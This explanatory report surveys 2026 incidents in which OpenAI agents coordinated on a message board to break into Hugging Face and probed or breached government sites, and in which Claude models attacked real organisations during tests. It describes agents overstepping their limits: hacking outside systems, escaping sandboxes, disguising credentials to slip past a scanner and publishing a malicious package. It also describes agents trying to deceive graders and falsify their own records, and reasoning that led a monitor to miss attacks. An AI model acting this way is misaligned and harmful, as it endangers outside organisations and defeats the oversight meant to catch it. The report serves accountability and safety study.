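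Even so, the investigators estimated that they had identified the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, based on tracing a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them used the board.

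### What they wanted from Hugging Face

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra recounts finding that the models had not hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. She had assumed they had when she began the investigation. Theft was the obvious explanation in July, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* told readers that the models had hacked the company "to steal the answers."

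Within four hours of the first message on the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let them produce the right flag for any task without attacking anything. But they did not think a correct flag would be enough. Some had read the ExploitGym paper, in which Wang and colleagues call capturing the flag necessary but not sufficient. In the published version of the test, another AI model reads the agent's transcript and judges whether it used the assigned flaw. The agents expected the same check, partly because of the warning in their prompts. Those that had already seen a computed flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the judge would find it in their transcripts and disqualify them.

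The agents therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. They worked on several large projects on the board with this aim before anyone broke into Hugging Face, and the search for Hugging Face credentials grew out of those projects. Agents hoped that records of other test runs stored there would contain clues. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people. At least 96 of the transcripts contain small, successful trials of this.

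To see why agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents expressed during the hour when joining peaked, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason expressed for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
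| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 must have mentioned both the scorer and solutions or earlier attempts. When limited to one main reason, the tagging model labeled around 60% with the scorer and roughly 30% with solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also point out that the categories overlap, since an agent might look for the record of an earlier attempt to learn about the scoring.

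OpenAI emphasizes a different motive. It says in its technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", and in its summary it calls this a primary driver of the incident. But OpenAI also says there that in many cases, reasoning about the scorer kept agents working on Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. The two accounts are compatible, but the investigators' account better explains why agents kept going once they had the answers. The difference affects prevention, because hiding the answers better might stop an agent that is looking for a solution but would do little to stop one that is trying to deceive the grader.

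The agents could have passed without any of this, because OpenAI used its own version of the scorer, which checked the flag and ignored how the agent had obtained it. An agent only had to submit the flag it had already computed. OpenAI said the agents did everything "for no improvement on evaluation score". If they had submitted those flags, OpenAI would have credited its models with attacks they had never carried out, some of them impossible. Wang and colleagues had a fairly dependable way to prevent this in their better AI judge, which agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts they used to validate it.

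The agents never discovered their mistake, and by 13 July they had found no general way past the check they imagined. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, and does not know what they would have submitted.

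### How separate agents became a group

OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, started the main message board. It had concluded that its assigned flaw could not expose the flag, because the program discarded the data the flaw affected. It had also noticed traces of other agents in the package service, and it left a message there asking for ideas. One agent that discovered the board reasoned, "We've found other agents!" Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

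OpenAI thinks this readiness to cooperate came from training. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange information through an official collaboration tool, and it found rare cases in training where agents without the tool improvised a substitute. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared system, often to aid its own memory, and another found the note and inferred that other agents were there. In one training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents passing each other data, rose sharply. The first message board was running while the internal research model trained, so the model may also have learned from it that such boards are useful.

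Some agents soon took charge of others. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget took over its notes and began assigning work. The investigators call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of its name removed. "We can coordinate broad coalition," it reasoned, "but too many duplicate efforts." It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

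PHASEONE[big] played only a secondary role in the attack on Hugging Face, where other coordinators divided the work. The agents' rules for avoiding clashes sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to pause.

Agents sometimes risked their own tasks to help the group. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to try experiments that might ruin their own attempts but would help the others learn about the test. One volunteer had to accept "permadeath" before it could proceed. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, hesitated and then agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." On 9 July an agent announced an experiment that might crash its environment and never reported back.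 Within about ten minutes, others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment.

Cotra describes this as altruism towards peers, and some agents used the word "altruistic" in their reasoning. The sacrifice was often smaller than it looks, because many volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Helping others was the least common reason among the sampled agents that joined the attack. It seems to have mattered more in the experiments than in the decision to hack Hugging Face.

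Messages from other agents could also override an agent's doubts. One agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission ("Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!"), although no person had authorised anything. METR suggests that agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions, possibly because they were trained to work together, but its investigation did not cover this question.

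The board's influence was clearest on 11 July. When an agent confirmed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. That share quickly rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active at the time, though some may have joined only briefly. These agents had all found the board and stayed on it for hours, so the figure doesn't show how the tens of thousands of others would have behaved.

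### Agents that knew it was out of bounds

The agents did not mistake the attack for part of their assignment. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often remarked that they or others were doing something unintended, and that none concluded otherwise. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one reasoned. Another called the attack "outside intended scope" but decided to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it."

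A few agents refused. One that OpenAI quotes saw what was happening on the board and called it "clearly unethical", adding, "We won't." Others objected only to particular acts. An agent with a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines left them alone but kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed sending a polite email, from a machine that agents had already hacked, to ask the owner of a private dataset for access. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, the manipulation of people to get into a system, and the first accepted the veto.

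No agent in the transcripts alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to report and did not look for one. "We can notify? No user," one reasoned after finding evidence of the breach. METR concludes that ethical concerns only rarely limited what the agents did.

OpenAI calls the episode an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, long runs, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. An attack this large may require that combination, but OpenAI's own review found cheating, probing and improvised communication in ordinary training, some of it on tasks unrelated to hacking, so each of these behaviors could recur elsewhere. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers think better security alone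 will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

The agents' instructions and supporting software also made a difference. The July tests used only a light, generic system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), whereas OpenAI's commercial products tell models to stay within bounds. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the prompt and supporting software used in ChatGPT. This preliminary result comes from OpenAI's own test and does not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. Even a hundredfold reduction may leave a few agents that break in among tens of thousands, and the July message board started with a single request for help.

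## Which government, university and other sites did OpenAI's agents also reach?

OpenAI's agents had been getting onto other organisations' websites for months before they attacked Hugging Face. Most of these agents were looking up statistics and had no hacking task, but some tried to break in when they couldn't get the data the usual way. One attempt, on an Australian government server, succeeded. OpenAI had disclosed little of this before outside researchers and the Australian prime minister made it public in September.

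### The model that posted to GitHub

OpenAI disclosed a milder case first, on 20 July, a day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

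In an internal test, OpenAI gave one of its models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made to the small model towards the end of training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which are to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its sandbox blocked the upload, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, found one and posted its entry.

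The model did escape its sandbox here, but it did not break into GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the technique, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

On another task, the model searched for other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the model after detecting a credential. The model then disguised the credential to get past the scanner, and told its user it was doing so.

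OpenAI paused the model because its pre-deployment tests had missed this behaviour and its controls judged actions one at a time, so they could accept each step of a sequence that nobody would have approved as a whole. The company restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows an entire session. It replayed some of the earlier misbehaviour and rated everything the monitor missed as low severity, including a case where the model tried to log in to other employees' machines without good reason. OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access. On the day it published this account, its responders were finding Hugging Face credentials among its own agents' files.

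In another case, unlike at Hugging Face, a model attacked a real website by mistake. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation from August. Irregular, an outside testing company, was running capture-the-flag exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and the model exploited the real website, believing it was part of the test.

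### A German wiki and other borrowed sites

The first public sign of a wider problem came on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. The agents had used the site from 24 May to 22 June to trade answers and ways of getting data, much as other agents were then using the package service inside OpenAI.

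A moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. One agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and directed the others to a page whose name began with "ZZZ". Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the incident a hacking attempt, and that OpenAI rejected that description based on its own analysis. OpenAI has a point about most of the posts, since posting on a wiki that accepts public edits does not require a break-in, but the agents' efforts to defeat the moderator's clean-up are harder to excuse.

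It is unclear how early OpenAI knew. The researchers found that OpenAI employees had visited the wiki after the agents' activity, and on 5 September the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed what it called the "wiki incident". Reuters, citing four unnamed people, reported that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI said claims that its legal team "discouraged investigation of the incident are false." Willison called this denial quite narrow, but he also thought a cover-up would make no sense because the evidence was on dozens of public websites.

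More sites turned up within days. Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters found that investigators' counts differed but all exceeded ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008, the personal sites of two Polish tech workers, and link-shortening services at two universities. Some of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud addresses, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but this is weak evidence on its own because Microsoft rents the same cloud to many others. On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about what he called a "more sprawling and significant campaign" than the company had disclosed.

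### How outsiders found the break-in attempts

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, began its own search after the wiki report. On 23 September it published its first results in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). Urlquery is a security service that opens suspicious links that people submit in its own browser and publishes a report of what happened. Agents with restricted web access had been submitting links so that they could read pages through these reports. Because the reports were public, the researchers could examine tens of thousands of requests.

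Transluce later found similar traces in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had also used to fetch pages. Neither service recorded the agents' reasoning, so the researchers inferred each task from the data requested. They could not see private scans or requests made by other routes, so their evidence could be missing a successful break-in.

The activity seems to have escalated. Cable and colleagues have weak evidence from November 2025 of agents looking up theme park and Thai government statistics. On 6 March 2026 an agent seeking Thai drug-enforcement figures tried a direct request, then a service that converts web pages to text, then a small program of its own. By late May agents were probing sites for security flaws. The researchers think the agents may have learned to do this over one or more training runs, but do not consider it proved. It would fit OpenAI's finding that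 training had rewarded its models for breaking through obstacles on unrelated tasks.

The table lists the attempted break-ins that investigators can date, along with the one that succeeded.

| Site | Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents wanted | Outcome | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Library data | No sign of success | Not directly established |
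| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | University statistics | No sign of success | Tied to the wiki agents, which OpenAI confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | Apparently failed | Similar tactics, but no confident attribution |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | School counselling and bullying figures | Failed | Many requests carried a tag beginning "oai" |
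| Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, Australia | 18 June | Medical spending | Succeeded | OpenAI admits it |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Health and prescription statistics | No sign of success | Tied to the wiki agents |

### United States and Canada

On 25 September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted US government websites. Other outlets described this in very different terms. Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) reported that the agents "tampered with" sites at the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and that OpenAI did not find out until much later. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*, used "infiltrated" for the same three agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents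 accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, was more careful, reporting that the agents accessed data at the SEC and the Census Bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that agents made more than 200,000 requests to an Education Department site on 17 June. The requests included a crude and unsuccessful SQL injection, an attempt to slip a database command into an ordinary query. The agents were apparently answering a question from DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to students reported as victims of race-related bullying. More than 10,000 requests carried the "oai" tag, and 99.6% of those matched the terms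 of this question.

In Canada, the researchers found 899 requests, 13 of which carried attacks. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that US and Canadian officials said they had found no sign of compromise. It also describes Transluce as doubting OpenAI's responsibility in both cases, whereas Cable and colleagues raise those doubts about the Canadian one.

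Most of the other US activity was heavy scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages. It reached sites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the SEC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. The agents sometimes broke a site's stated rules, but Transluce found no case in these records where they obtained anything that was not already public. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) also describes OpenAI's disclosure as one of access to data. The evidence for the American sites therefore does not support words like "infiltrated".

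Agents sought government data on three continents, counting the Thai statistics. The documented attempts to hack government sites were all in North America and Australia, and the only confirmed break-in was at the Australian Medicare portal.

### The Australian Medicare portal

Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and publishes spending figures through an online portal. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the June intrusion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

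Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June UTC).

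There the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way to regain access.

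Australian officials' account, as summarised by the AI Incident Database, is similar but sounds worse. They said the agent got past repeated blocks, read public and non-public files, and wrote "files", in the plural, to an internal server. They too knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Even a harmless test file matters, because an intruder who can write to a server may be able to plant something harmful on it.

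Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced on 23 September that the agents had tried to breach four government websites and succeeded at one. He also said that day that there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reported that the government was still checking whether the agents had breached other systems.

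Some security researchers doubted that the agent had hacked anything. Martin (2026) examined archived copies of the portal in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* and found that the portal's own code directed visitors to an address that required no login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. At that point neither side had released the agent's logs, and OpenAI had said only that its models "took actions we did not intend".

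The doubts look weaker now because OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which ministers released a few days after Martin's article, describes the agent running instructions on the server and creating a file there. An address without a login would explain how the agent reached the server, but not how it did either of those things. Services Australia's security staff had also confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was real. The portal may well have been badly set up, but the agent still used it in a way its owners had not allowed.

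In another outside review, staff at the cybersecurity company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on the public traces. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents had reached a pre-production system (a copy of a site used for testing changes) at the Institute of Health and Welfare. Some requests returned data, all of it public as far as the investigators know. They also found a wiki post from 21 June in which an agent asked for the institute's prescription figures, so agents were still working on such tasks three days after the Medicare break-in.

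Some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, and Majid and colleagues could not rule out, from public evidence alone, that the agents had accessed sensitive data. The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026) described this as a cover-up but also reported that the company could not determine whether it was deliberate.

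### What OpenAI knew, and whom it told

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's security team reviewed past training and test runs, and by 12 August it had documented the Medicare break-in. OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), drawing on the *Guardian*, describes the notice as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, signed "Best". Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

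The Australian response was also delayed. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and began work on the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. It informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute.

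In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI conceded that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologised for its response. It said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, where OpenAI again conceded that it had mishandled the case, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government's response included a task force and a rapid review by its agencies.

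On 25 September OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of affected parties, including governments, universities and public agencies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that over 100 had been notified by the following day. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists activity ranging from bypassed access controls and the use of exposed credentials to "agent spam", OpenAI's term for unwanted posts on other people's sites, so the total is not a count of break-ins. Agents had also sent some of OpenAI's training and evaluation data to outside services, and the company had to remove user images from hosting sites.

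The activity may have continued after OpenAI tightened its controls in July. Cable and colleagues found similar traffic on urlquery as late as 16 September. Nolan (2026) reported in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange that month. The traffic does not prove that OpenAI's models were responsible, because other companies' models behave similarly. In October, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* described models from MiniMax, Zhipu and xAI trying to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency while answering benchmark questions. The volunteers did not establish that any model had succeeded.

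## How did Claude models come to attack real organisations during tests?

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude models had done anything similar. By the next day it had found break-ins at three organisations, and it found a fourth case in August. The Claude models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents had defeated a sandbox to reach Hugging Face. In the UK AI Security Institute's case, which also involved a Claude model, the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

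### A test network that was online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) identifies the outside partner that built the tests as Irregular, whose exercise also led an OpenAI model to attack a real website. Every test was a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. In its prompts, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not say which systems the model could attack or where it could look for the flag.

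The test machines were in fact online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither noticed until Anthropic's July review. The models had been through their normal safety training but ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic adds to its public products. In each run, one agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs. It told the organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had not noticed anything. The AI agents that did the searching missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR's outside investigation, and found the fourth break-in among the runs the agents had missed.

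Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, says a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no new cases as severe as the four already known. Milder ones may exist, and Anthropic was relying on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models, but the search found all four known cases independently, which is some reason to trust it.

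### The four cases

The earliest case, in January 2026, began with an accident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target the same network address as another machine, which cut the target off and made the exercise impossible. The model detected this and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another set-up error. It tried to end the task seven more times. Meanwhile it kept looking for the flag, and found a machine belonging to an outside organisation. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed settings to make the system easier to enter, and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

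Anthropic found that only about 1% of this model's reasoning passages mentioned that the machine might belong to a stranger, and that none raised the question of whether the model had permission. Anthropic still considers this the least worrying of the four cases, largely because the model kept trying to stop.

Anthropic gives no exact dates for the other three, but says the earliest go back to April. In one of the three, Claude Opus 4.7 ran the same exercise four times, trying to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the correct target for about 1,800 steps without finding the name. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of all the business's users, read private chats and deleted an account.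 The attack ended when the business's server stopped responding.

Opus 4.7 recognised that the business was real in all four runs, but did not stop for that reason in any of them. Anthropic said in July that this case had the most serious impact of the three it had found. The agents also found accounts whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created these accounts, so these four may not have been the first to make the mistake.

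The third case involved an unreleased Anthropic research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. Its exercise went as planned until the target machine, which was set to run for only 24 hours, shut down. The model searched for the machine and reached the public internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its original target had been set up for other contestants. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, where it downloaded files and installed a remote-control program. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped. This was the only one of the four cases in which a model stopped because it realised its target was real.

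### The package that Mythos 5 published

Claude Mythos 5 carried out what Anthropic considers the most worrying of the four attacks. It found a document in its exercise indicating that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a certain Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because it reaches victims through software they trust.

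The model spent most of its session trying to open a PyPI account. It needed an email address, and to get one it looked for a phone number. It tried and failed to pay for the number, first with credentials for payment services and then with cryptocurrency. Eventually it found a free email provider that PyPI accepted, opened the account and published three versions of the package.

PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour (Anthropic first reported about 90 minutes in its September assessment and corrected this a day later), but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database. The session timed out while the model was preparing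 another malicious package.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that the environment might be real. It noted that uploading to the actual PyPI would be a real-world attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the environment was staged. It did not recognise the genuine authorities that had issued the security certificates it saw, and it took a system date in 2026 as proof of a simulation. When the security companies' scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

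### From "operational failure" to misalignment

In its July account, Anthropic mostly accepted the models' stated reasoning. It said they had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test). It also noted that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped, and took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

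Six weeks later Anthropic withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements to judge what they believed. It now judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had shown biased reasoning, reading evidence selectively in ways that justified what they were already doing, and recklessness, continuing with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still maintained that the models had pursued no goals beyond their exercises and had not hidden what they did. It also believed that the break-ins would not have happened if the test machines had been offline, as intended.

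Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the recorded runs. In some, its researchers stopped a run partway and asked the model a question. In others, they edited what the model had just seen and let it continue, often with another Claude model simulating outside systems. They repeated each experiment many times and used AI graders to classify the results, so the comparisons are more reliable than any single percentage.

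One experiment tested whether Mythos 5 could tell a real system from a simulated one. The researchers showed each result the model had received during the attack, without context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly treated a result as coming from a real system in only about 1% of its steps. It could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while attacking.

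The model's answers also changed as the attack went on. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of replies that its actions might affect the real world. This fell to about 15% by step 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package, though the evidence had not become weaker. The model was also more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers said that nobody running the test would read its answer (27% of replies, against 13% otherwise). Anthropic calls this effect small.

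The researchers then made the surroundings look more real just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it attacked in about 45% of runs either way. If believing it was in a simulation had caused the attacks, weakening that belief should have made them less common. This is the best evidence against Anthropic's July explanation, though the researchers measured what the model wrote, which may differ from what determined its actions.

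When the researchers added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when three further steps separated the reminder from the harmful action. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction, and it saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model cases.

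### Did the models believe it?

The reasons differ from model to model. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions. Its mistake was about permission. In 75% of answers it described its access as authorised, apparently because it could reach the business from the test network and the name matched. When asked who had authorised it, it always answered that nobody had. In the replays, further proof that the business was real made no difference, but a banner prohibiting access cut the share of runs in which the model touched the system from about 69% to 23%, and an instruction from the person running the test cut it to zero.

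The research model comes closest to an honest mistake, since it put real effort into finding out where it was. But it too was more sceptical of evidence that the internet was real than of evidence that it was not. It counted 31% of its observations as signs of the real internet, while a separate copy, shown the same observations one at a time, counted 66%. The replays also weaken Anthropic's hopeful conclusion from July. When the researchers restarted the run from the moment the model had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic's single good example may have been largely luck.

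Telling the model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty would probably have prevented this attack. When the researchers told the research model this, it always ended the exercise within four steps of finding that its target had gone. The Opus 4.6 version had tried to quit eight times with a command that did not work. This fits OpenAI's observation that its agents attacked Hugging Face when their tasks offered no safe way to stop.

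Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic found no sign in its written reasoning that it knew it was being misleading, so the company also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps in which the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. Anthropic regards this as weak evidence, and the tools can produce false details. When the researchers challenged the model for continuing despite a possible risk of harm, it withdrew its admission of risk in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. This would look insincere in a person, but Anthropic's researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

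This reasoning can also mislead the systems meant to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the run as a simulation. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

### Newer models and the causes in training

To compare models, Anthropic built artificial versions of the incidents. One was a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could not solve within its stated limits, and the researchers counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Another gave the model coding and data tasks that it could complete only by testing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox.

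| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise (% of runs) | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its production models across all these tests. That is clearly true of the hacking exercise, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but each still did something severely harmful in nearly a third of the hacking runs. They did so only after saying, correctly this time, that the situation was fake. The system running the test actively tries to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

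A third scenario imitated part of the attack on Hugging Face, including a message board where other agents had left instructions. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. This training experiment supports OpenAI's view that rewarded cheating contributed to the real attack, though it was simplified and used another company's model.

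Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Because much of a model's training takes place in simulations, Mythos 5 may have learned to assume that it was in one whenever it was unsure. In a training exercise that involved buying a ticket, it reasoned that using a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Anthropic found this kind of excuse for reckless or dishonest acts in only about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, and it became less common as training went on.

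Anthropic is more confident that it made a mistake when it left out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had trained two versions, one of them partly on these exercises. Weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It later trained a copy from the same midpoint in training with a wider set of such exercises. The copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

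### The UK AI Security Institute's case

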